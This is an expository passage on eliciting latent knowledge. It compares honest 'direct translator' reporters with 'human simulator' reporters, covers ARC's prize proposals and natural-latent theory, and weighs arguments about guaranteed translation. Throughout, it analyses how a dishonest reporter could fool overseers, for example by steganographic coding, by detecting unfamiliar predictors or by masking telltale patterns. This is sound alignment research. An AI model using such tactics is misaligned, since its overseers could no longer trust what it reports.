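If a robber has put up a perfect screen, O′(s′) is the same as it would be if the diamond were there, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases. But the atoms are in different places, so c(s′) is different.

The direct translator contains c, which has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, a person or a screen, while the human simulator contains P and O, which describe what people believe and what they would see. If the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and then fields, c may become longer and slower to compute, but P and O stay the same. Beyond some point the human simulator is simpler, so a preference for simplicity favors it.

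Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and that change according to how many of their neighbors are alive. They imagine people in this world who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and who think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally (a *glider*). The predictor simulates every cell. A direct translator must contain the exact cell pattern for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be both shorter and faster than the direct translator.

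The example shows that the reversal is possible, but it was built for that purpose. Christiano and colleagues admit that the series from solid objects to fields can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The gap might also stay small if different learners tend to arrive at the same variables, which is the hope behind research on *natural latents*. But the gap may instead be so large that no translation exists. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the model's picture of the world.

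### Penalties on the reporter

If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, something other than their answers has to decide between them. A *regularizer* is an extra penalty, R, for some other property of the reporter:

total loss = question-answering loss + λR

λ sets the weight of the penalty R. When two reporters have equal question-answering losses, minimizing the total loss picks the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

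The simplest proposal for getting a direct translator rather than a human simulator is to penalize complexity. The human simulator must contain the whole human model, whereas the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Researchers could increase the direct translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The direct translator would then need only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need most of the human model. This works as long as the concepts have short definitions in the predictor's terms. In the Game of Life example, the definition of even one object can be longer than the whole human model.

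Penalizing *computation time* is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what happened, while the human simulator has to infer it from the footage. The direct translator could still be slow, since almost any question might require it to read a great many of the predictor's ten trillion variables. But if the training questions require enough inference from the footage, the direct translator could be faster than the human simulator however large the predictor is.

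The breaker replies that people may not be able to come up with the questions the builder needs, which are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state. Some problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are hard, but the predictor can't solve them either, so they give the direct translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't find a general way to produce suitable questions, but they couldn't rule one out.

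The two reporters also differ in when they can answer. The predictor computes the forecast video last, so the video is *downstream* of everything else. A reporter that relies on it is suspicious, because an honest one should be able to use earlier results. The proposal is to penalize a reporter both for its own computation and for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads. Suppose again that a robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the cameras will ever show anything odd.

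A more careful robber rigs the camera first, so that it shows a diamond forever, and then takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people will believe the diamond is there whether or not he later takes it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty will favor it over honest translation.

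A direct translator also works with only one predictor. For example, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in a different network. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with many predictors, and researchers could penalize reporters for working with too many. However, a human simulator could quickly check that the predictor is the expected one and give nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description. Even a huge simulation can have a short description, since all its atoms may obey the same few laws.

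*Consistency checks* compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault system has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that everything looks fine. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, and the footage will show a diamond about half the time. People don't know about the effect, so they still estimate the chance of tampering at 1%.

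The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and a real defense in 1%. The human simulator has two explanations for the safe-looking footage that people consider equally likely, so it gives each about 25%. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas two unrelated events that each happened 25% of the time would coincide about 6% of the time. This lack of overlap shows that the reporter is reasoning backward from the footage, and training could penalize this pattern.

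A dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Learning this from the predictor seems to require many slow runs, but a model of intermediate size might be good enough. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N and the predictor has size 10¹²N, the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a direct translator. This is the least convincing of the counterexamples, since it depends on a fast model that happens to expose the right errors. Christiano and colleagues call the argument far from watertight. They were most excited about a related idea, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later pursued as a route to anomaly detection.

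None of these penalties passes the worst-case test, but several would make dishonest reporting harder. If Christiano and colleagues had to protect a real vault at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. This would work only if at least one reporter detected the tampering. Christiano put the chance of a worst-case solution to ELK at perhaps 50%.

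### The prize for new proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a strategy to handle every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. Entrants had to assume that translation could be arbitrarily long and slow, that simulating a person's reasoning was easy, that a reporter might be able to predict what people would believe before it could determine the truth, that the predictor had a shorter description than the human model, and that some tampering would never be discovered. ARC said that the situations where its known strategies fail may or may not arise in practice. A real network might have only some of these properties, so a strategy that failed the contest could still work.

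The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC had received 197 proposals by the end and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, and ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered. That might mean few simple ideas are left to find, but the entrants had also all started from the same report.

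The family of proposals with the most winners rewarded reporters for being useful to a second AI system. The direct translator's answers contain more information about what is happening, because they can differ between two situations that produce the same footage, while the human simulator gives the same answers in both. In the most common version, a second model guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded if the guesses are good.

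One problem with this is *steganography*, hiding one message inside another. A reporter could give a human simulator's answers and encode extra information in its choice of words. Allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent makes this harder. But the reporter could still invent facts that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon, and use them as a code. Researchers could leave out questions about the moon, but they have to ask about tampering, and when the footage doesn't settle whether tampering has occurred, the reporter can use its answer as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center considered steganography a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only steganography could defeat.

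Another winning proposal was to penalize the reporter in training if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers almost the same way on the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". But a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that can reverse the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change suddenly too.

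One entrant proposed testing reporters with interventions. Researchers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later steps of the computation, and check whether its other answers still make sense. With an honest reporter, removing the diamond should also change what happens when the robber opens the case. But a dishonest reporter could check a particular part of the predictor's state for signs of interference, interpret any it found as a coded instruction such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answer as a person would under that supposition. The change needed to encode the instruction could be smaller than a realistic one, in which case the test would select the coded change.

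Several people proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, with a penalty on how much each reporter differs from the previous one. Direct translation might be the simplest method for the first predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. This could fail if a predictor starts to forecast in a completely different way, for instance by tracking whole gliders in the Game of Life as well as individual cells. Even if the new method has little influence at first, a direct translator needs a new dictionary for it. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler, and the resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

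Another idea, which didn't win a prize, was to train the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data, and sufficiently good tampering could still fool that evaluator. Labeling each judgment with the evaluator's level of care would discourage this, but the reporter might then learn what the labeling process produces at each level. Its answers would be unreliable at levels the process could never reach.

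*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality given as an input, then in deployment asks for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. This may well improve answers that a slightly better evaluator could have checked. ARC's objection still applies where even the best available evaluators are wrong, because none of the training examples come from an ideal evaluator.

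## Whether humans and models share concepts

Translation would be much easier if the predictor already had a variable for the diamond's location. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a reason to hope for this. It holds that a wide variety of minds learning about the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. For example, trees have enough in common that anyone who examines one learns a lot about others. The concept of a tree would therefore also be useful to an alien or an AI system that had to predict forests.

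Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, support the hypothesis by noting that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones. The baby must therefore have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that machines share them too, because people have similar brains.

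### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why human values might need such a match. Suppose an AI system tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

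Wentworth treats a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximize expected utility, where most inputs to the utility function are unobserved. The victims the person cares about, for example, are represented by latent variables in the person's world model. The person wants the true utility to be high, not just their estimate of it. But they may never learn the true values of the inputs, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is now happy. Some inputs, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not correspond to anything real.

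Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all the effects of an action. Some actions might not even fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve it either, because their choices can't reveal how much they care about strangers whom those choices will never affect.

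An AI system that plans with the human's world model may therefore predict badly, while one that plans with a better model may lack the variables that the human's utility function takes as inputs. The pointers problem is to work out what a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means. This is the translation problem applied to everything a person values. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

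One commenter objected that no general method for matching models should decide such cases, because the right way to carry a value into a new ontology depends on what the person would endorse. The believer who loses her faith can stop helping the poor or continue for other reasons, and a matching procedure can't make that choice for her. The objection seems right here, but it is weaker for diamonds and trees, where a match probably exists and the difficulty is finding it.

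### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a match must exist. Suppose a model's observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions in a container of gas. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature mediates between the two regions of the gas, because someone who knows it can't predict the molecules in one region any better by studying those in the other. A latent is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature is also very nearly redundant, because it can be measured with a thermometer in either region. A *natural latent* is one that both mediates and is redundant.

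Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. With two parts, the mediation error ε_med is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that each part still carries about the other when Λ is known. The redundancy error ε_red is a limit on the entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), which measure how uncertain Λ remains after someone has seen one part. If Λ mediates and another latent, Λ′, is redundant over the same two parts, then

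H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

When the errors are zero, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ′, and Λ accounts for everything they share, so Λ must contain Λ′.

The bound follows from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into two pieces:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. The other term is the information X₁ adds about Λ′ once Λ is known. This is at most ε_red + ε_med, because X₂ also determines Λ′ to within ε_red, and X₁ adds at most ε_med of information about X₂ once Λ is known.

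The main result applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent may use any latent that mediates between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂, since each trivially mediates between the parts, and Alice's latent can be computed from each of these only if it is redundant. If both agents' latents are natural, each can be computed from the other.

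The theorem also suggests why minds might converge on the same concepts without trying to. A natural latent carries the least information of any variable that mediates, so it suits a system that can pass only limited information between parts of its predictions. It also carries the most information of any redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single observation.

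But natural latents don't always exist. If two strings of ten random bits are identical in their first five places and independent in the rest, the five shared bits are an exact natural latent. But suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. A constant latent leaves all 0.53 bits of dependence between the sensors unexplained. If the latent instead copies the first sensor, someone who sees only the second is still uncertain about it by 0.47 bits. Neither latent is a useful approximation, because both errors are large compared with the total dependence.

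### A biased coin

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. The bias mediates exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second half from the first. It is also roughly redundant. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, each half contains about 300 heads, give or take 11, so both halves lead to nearly the same estimate. One observer might record the bias as a probability of 0.6 and another as odds of 1.5 to 1, but either number can be computed from the other.

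Neither half determines the bias to many decimal places, though, so Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser variable for their numerical example: whether most flips came up heads. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the majority in each batch. She starts by treating every bias as equally likely. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The mediation error is zero, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit of uncertainty before any flips.

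The translation here works only from a model that tracks the bias to one that tracks just which side usually wins, because the winning side alone isn't enough to recover the bias. The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Even if Carol knows that both batches came up mostly heads, seeing 900 heads in the first should make her expect far more than 501 in the second.

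### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, at least about the observations in question. But the vault's predictor is useful because it predicts better than people do, for instance about plans that secretly corrupt a camera. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell have no comparable result for small disagreements in prediction. They allow the agents to disagree about other observations, so the theorem could still apply to the parts of the world that people predict well.

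It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the latent. Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but that function may be long and hard to find, as it could be for a predictor that represents only atoms. Bob's latent might even be the raw data in X₁, and translating it would then mean recognizing objects from scratch.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests a test that could narrow the search for shared concepts. Suppose an interpretability researcher finds directions in a network's activations that mediate between two parts of the data and can be determined fairly precisely from either part alone. Those directions must then be roughly equivalent to any natural latent that a person uses for the same parts. The researcher wouldn't have to guess the network's algorithm first. The test might also rule out some of the rival decompositions that fit a network equally well, but only for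 variables that are natural latents.

Many human concepts may fail the conditions for natural latents. Wentworth points out that people care about the difference between a real smile and a grimace that looks the same, and no single photograph determines which it is. The diamond's location has the same problem whenever the cameras are fooled. Suppose the footage always shows a diamond, but there is a 1% chance that it shows a picture on a screen. The uncertainty about whether the diamond is there is then only 0.08 bits, so the concept counts as nearly redundant. But the theorem's bound is twice the redundancy error, or 0.16 bits, and a model with no information about the screen would satisfy it. Because the errors are averages, the guarantee can hold even if the translation fails in every case of tampering. Natural latents are therefore more promising for ordinary concepts than for the cases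 that motivated ELK.

### Later versions of the theory

A natural latent is *deterministic* if each part determines it, and *stochastic* if the second part adds little to what the first reveals about it. Deterministic ones are rarer. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that after about 20 hours of work on the proof, they found a fatal flaw in a step that could increase the error without limit. The online version of *Natural Latents* includes a correction. Harwood and Gillen still believed the claim, because in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

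Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and others soon reduced this to 96. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, the upper limit on the deterministic error falls from almost 18 bits to just under one. One bit is still the difference between knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question and having no idea. The result therefore settles the question in principle, but it won't be much use in practice until the factor is closer to 2.

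*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A *Solomonoff inductor* is an idealized reasoner that favors the shortest programs that could have produced its data. When it has descriptions of several objects, a string Λ mediates if Λ, together with a separate string of details for each object, is about as short as the shortest description of the whole collection. Another string, Λ′, is redundant if, for each object taken alone, Λ′ plus some details is about as short as the shortest description of that object. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, the theorem guarantees a short program that computes Λ′ from Λ.

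In the example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. If the customer sorts drinks by color and the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, the customer may point at a blue drink and receive a pink one. But if the drinks fall into groups, with a natural latent within each group and nothing in common between groups, two inductors that look for this structure will find the same groups and nearly equivalent descriptions of each. Pointing at one drink is then enough to show the bartender which kind the customer wants.

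This comes closer to what a translator needs, because it limits the length of the translation and doesn't require two probability distributions to match. But it doesn't limit the running time, and a short program can take impractically long to finish. The inductors must also share their background knowledge and already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". Trained networks also don't come anywhere near the shortest possible descriptions of their data, which no algorithm can find in general.

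*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name and explains that it has similar aims. The theory replaces the single latent with a collection of latents, each contributing to a particular subset of the observations. Suppose 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, and the clusters into two groups. A good model has a variable for each group's position, a variable for each cluster's position within its group, and some noise for each point. The theory scores a model by taking every subset of the points, adding up the information in all the variables that contribute to it, and comparing the total with the information in the subset itself. A model that puts everything into one variable can score well on all 36 points together but scores badly on any single point, because all the information in that variable counts toward the point's total.

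If two models both score perfectly, each variable in one is a function of the matching variable in the other together with the more general variables above it. The agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. If the scores are imperfect, information about one concept can leak into neighboring ones, and the guarantee has to cover a larger set of variables. A hierarchy of variables looks more like human language than a single latent does, since people have words for both spaniels and dogs. The result still assumes that both sides already divide the observations in the same way.

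### Evidence from chess and from other networks

Chess is a good test of whether trained networks share human concepts. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, layer by layer and at successive stages of training. The concepts included material advantage, king safety and mobility, and many came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Many of the concepts became much easier to predict as training went on.

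Successful probes don't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, material accounted for most of what the concepts could explain, and king safety and mobility became more important later. Human players also learn to count pieces before they learn to judge a king's position. This is fairly strong evidence of overlap, but chess makes overlap more likely because AlphaZero receives the board as squares and pieces, the same basic objects a human player starts with, and nothing on the board is hidden.

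The overlap is also incomplete. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept from example positions and the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, and all four did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

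People can therefore learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts, which supports a weak form of explanatory optimism. But four grandmasters are a small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with similar puzzles. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that a second network couldn't learn, which are the kind that would make translation hard. The grandmasters learned to find better moves, but it is harder to check whether they had learned AlphaZero's concept or formed a useful one of their own.

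Other studies compare networks with each other. Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. Its main measure is how many of an item's nearest neighbors in one network's activations are also among its nearest neighbors in another's. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker ones. Better language models, though trained on text, also matched vision models more closely on pictures and their captions. But the match between language and vision reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

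Wentworth and Lorell also mention that researchers can often merge networks successfully. The article they cite is about combining fine-tuned versions of language models, which often start from the same network, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even separately trained networks mostly learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at the scale on which people live. They could converge because they share this material, in which case a predictor trained on thousands of unfamiliar sensors might not converge with them. Similar neighborhoods also don't imply identical variables, just as identical answers didn't imply them in the small networks that told odd from even.

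## Whether a translation can be guaranteed

Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they want a training method that works even in the worst case. One group of alignment researchers argues that if such a method could safely answer even one case beyond human understanding, it could be repeated until it answered far more than seems reasonable. They take this as a sign that no such method is possible.

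### What a guarantee would require

The argument is about a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of cases, C, in which the question has an objective answer. C contains an *easy set*, E, of cases that people can answer without error. People can also tell whether any given case belongs to E. For the vault, E might contain the plans that use only one actuator. In another example, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and E contains the essays that use only a child's vocabulary.

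A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers yes when the truth is no. It is allowed to answer no when the truth is yes, because this mistake only makes people reject a safe plan, while a false yes could make them carry out a plan that loses the diamond. A reporter is *helpful* if it correctly answers yes to at least one case outside E. A reporter that isn't helpful can easily be conservative by memorizing people's labels and answering no to everything else.

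An *automated ontology identifier* is a method that takes a predictor and some labeled cases from E, and always returns a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. A predictor could be a giant lookup table with nothing inside to translate, so the method has to succeed only if the predictor does *useful computation*. This means that some simple function of the predictor's internal values would make a conservative and helpful reporter. For example, the average of neurons 137 and 199 might be high only when the diamond is in the vault. The argument leaves "simple" undefined. A looser definition makes suitable predictors easier to find but the right function harder to pick out.

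### Adding one case at a time

Let T be the set of cases where the true answer is yes, and let B₀ and B₁ be the sets of cases to which two reporters answer yes. If both reporters are conservative, B₀ and B₁ lie entirely within T, so

B₀ ∪ B₁ ⊆ T

People can combine the two reporters into one that answers yes whenever either does, and the combined reporter will never give a false yes.

Now let B₀ contain the cases in E that people have labeled yes. The method returns a new reporter that also answers yes to at least one case outside E. Since the reporter is conservative, this answer must be right, and researchers can add the case to the training data as if a person had labeled it. They then train another predictor, run the method on the larger easy set and get at least one more case. They might have to change what the predictor learns, for instance by making it predict the bottom half of each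 video frame from the top half.

A *fixed point* of this process is a set of yes answers that another round would not enlarge. Suppose researchers can always find a suitable predictor as long as some yes case is still missing. The only fixed point is then T itself. The combined reporter would answer yes to every case in T and no to every other case, so it would be right about everything in C. (The original statement has the easy set grow until it equals C. That can't be quite right if C contains hard cases where the answer is no, because the process adds only yes cases.)

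The argument's proponents present it as a reductio ad absurdum of the guarantees, not as a recommended way to solve ELK. They don't claim a formal impossibility result, and they haven't proved that the process would converge to the fixed point. Even if it did, it could be hopelessly slow. A vault with 500 on-off actuators has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings, and if half of them are safe, adding one safe setting per round would take about 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds. The proponents reply that even an impractical process would show that people's labels are enough, in principle, to extend a concept very far.

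### The mirror-imaged dog

The proponents consider a reporter that is right about everything in C absurd because extending a concept to strange cases seems to require knowledge of human values, which the labels don't provide. ELK leaves values out on purpose. People label answers to questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" rather than "Should we carry out this plan?", so that the system learns their concepts and leaves the decisions to them.

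Values still affect how people revise their concepts. The organizers of a paragliding event were sorting pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot without a local license arrived from abroad. They could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and the choice depended on what they wanted the categories for.

In a stranger case, a plan for robotic surgery on someone's dog would turn its whole body into its mirror image, and the owner asks, "Will the dog be healthy?" Its organs would look normal, and even an autopsy would find nothing wrong. But many biological molecules have left- and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness couldn't have supplied a label that covered this.

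If the plan mirrored the diamond instead, the diamond would still be in the vault and nobody would mind. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is also harmless. So a reporter can't tell from geometry alone which changes it can safely ignore, since that depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. Programmers could make the reporter refuse all questions about mirror images, but the proponents expect other examples to turn up. They conclude that a reporter needs to know people's values whether it extends a concept indefinitely or stops before going too far. They ask where it could have learned these values, if not from the labels.

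The example is a little misleading, because whether the dog will starve is a question of fact rather than values. The owner could find out by asking, "Will the dog be able to eat?" Values come in when someone decides whether "healthy" should include being able to eat. The example therefore shows the danger of relying on one question more clearly than it shows a limit on translation, although the owner would still have to think of the better question.

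### Replies to the argument

Some critics object that C changes during the argument. It is supposed to contain only cases with an objective answer, so it should leave out a case where someone grinds the diamond to dust inside the vault. But the puzzle about values comes from cases where the concept needs revising. If C excludes these cases, a reporter could be right about all of C without knowing anyone's values, but if C includes them, there is little reason to believe researchers could always find a suitable predictor. The narrower reading fits ELK better, since the Alignment Research Center leaves ambiguous questions out of the problem.

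This reply seems to defeat the argument as a proof, but in practice nobody will have checked whether a new plan belongs to C before it reaches the reporter. A guarantee that applies only inside C is not much use unless the reporter can also detect plans outside C.

A reporter might deal with this by answering "ambiguous". A system that looks for plans where the answer is clearly yes can then avoid the ambiguous ones. If people want nobody to burn in a volcano, for example, the system can choose a future in which this is plainly true, without deciding for every possible arrangement of molecules whether it is a person. The proponents reply that recognizing ambiguity requires values too. A diamond in a new position and a mirrored dog are both absent from the training data, but the reporter has to treat only the dog as unfamiliar.

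The critics have the stronger argument here. They suggest that any set of labeled cases sits within a larger set that definitely doesn't go too far, such as the cases whose answers follow logically from the labels. The iteration could stop there. A conservative reporter is also allowed to answer no when the true answer is yes, so it can reject mirrored diamonds as well as mirrored dogs, and it needs to recognize only some of the harmless changes. But a reporter that rejects too many plans makes the system less useful than less careful competitors.

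Another reply is that iteration can't create information. Suppose researchers have used Bayes' rule to work out how probable each answer is, given all their labels. If they generate more labels from those probabilities, they learn nothing new. So if the process gets a case right after a thousand rounds, the answer must have been inferable from the original labels. The proponents accept this, but say that nobody knows how much can be inferred from the original labels. The thousand rounds might be steps in calculating a single Bayesian update.

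The reply is more damaging if the reporter is only probably right, and the proponents agree that perfect accuracy is unrealistic. If each new label has an independent 99% chance of being correct, a hundred of them will all be correct only 37% of the time. The proponents suggest training a separate predictor and reporter for each type of sensor (cameras, microphones and lidar, which measures distances with lasers) and accepting a yes only if all the reporters agree. If two reporters each had an independent 1% chance of error, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But the reporters would learn from the same labels about the same physical world, so they might make the same mistakes. A simpler remedy is to stop treating the reporter's guesses as equal to human labels. Its confidence would then fall as it moved further from the labeled cases, which would remove the paradox.

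The process can also continue forever without covering every case. Suppose the first reporter can classify only Hungarian essays shorter than 100,000 characters. The next one checks whether an essay ends in a space, deletes the space and passes the rest to the first reporter, so it can also classify essays of exactly 100,000 characters that end in a space. Another round adds essays one character longer that end in two spaces, and so on. Every round adds new cases, but none produces a reporter that can classify a long essay ending in a word.

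The proponents respond that the guarantee might need to cover a fixed share of the remaining cases instead of just one. If each round solved 10% of the remaining cases, only about 0.5% of the original cases would be left after 50 rounds. They acknowledge that this requirement is much stronger. It is also easier to doubt that any method could meet it, and the argument is much less surprising because it no longer draws so strong a conclusion from so weak a guarantee.

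One critic proposed dropping iteration altogether. If two possible worlds share the same labels and everything else available to the method, but the right answer to some hard case is yes in one and no in the other, a conservative reporter must answer no in both. The proponents object that the same reasoning would make it impossible to learn to tell cats from dogs. But the reasoning rules out only a guarantee, and a cat classifier can be very useful without one. People trust such classifiers because they have often worked, and there is no comparable record yet for translating unfamiliar ontologies.

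Friedl and colleagues base their theorems about ELK on a similar result, that an agent may pursue the wrong goal in new situations without becoming less capable. The theorems cover only training that depends on an agent's behavior, but ELK also lets researchers use the predictor's internal state, which might distinguish two cases that look the same from outside.

Even a formal version of the iteration argument would rule out only methods that extend a human concept automatically, with a guarantee, from a limited set of labels. People could still study a network piece by piece, learn its concepts themselves and decide how their own concepts should change.

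### Making the teacher's answers true

A different objection comes from logic, where an *interpretation* assigns things to words, and the same sentence can be true under one interpretation and false under another. "Snow is white" is true if "snow" refers to coal and "white" means black. Training a reporter is like searching for an interpretation. The teacher's answers are the sentences, and parts of the predictor's internal state are the things that the words can refer to. Any interpretation that makes the answers true gets a good score, even if it matches the word "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs. People who speak two human languages can point out mistakes in a translation between them, but the predictor has no way to report that its internal state has been misinterpreted.

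More labels would expose many bad dictionaries, because eggs and diamonds eventually behave differently. But a reporter could make a new dictionary for each case by working out what the teacher would say and then looking for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is true under some interpretation. Logicians using the theorem can choose what the words refer to. The reporter has to use what is in the network, but a large network has many parts to choose from. Such a reporter would technically be translating the predictor's state, yet it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

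The Alignment Research Center used a related reporter as a counterexample to some entries for its ELK prize. This reporter treats the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that settles a random choice. It uses the seed to pick a situation that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and describes it. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but contain no information about whether the diamond is there. This method is much simpler and faster than direct translation whenever human simulation is.

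The best reply is that an interpretation should also fit the way the network uses its parts. If some activations represent the diamond, changing them should change the predictor's forecasts about the diamond, whereas changing a representation of eggs would change its forecasts about eggs. Researchers use the same interventions to test a decomposition. As in that case, a sufficiently flexible alignment map can pass these tests even on a network with random weights, so researchers would also have to limit how complicated the interpretation can be. The objection is therefore closely related to the problem of finding the model's own variables, and it is a good reason not to rely on the teacher's answers alone.

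The objector wants to train the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The experts would explain small parts of the predictor at first and larger ones later. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes in their explanations, but it would at least have to use information about the predictor's structure.

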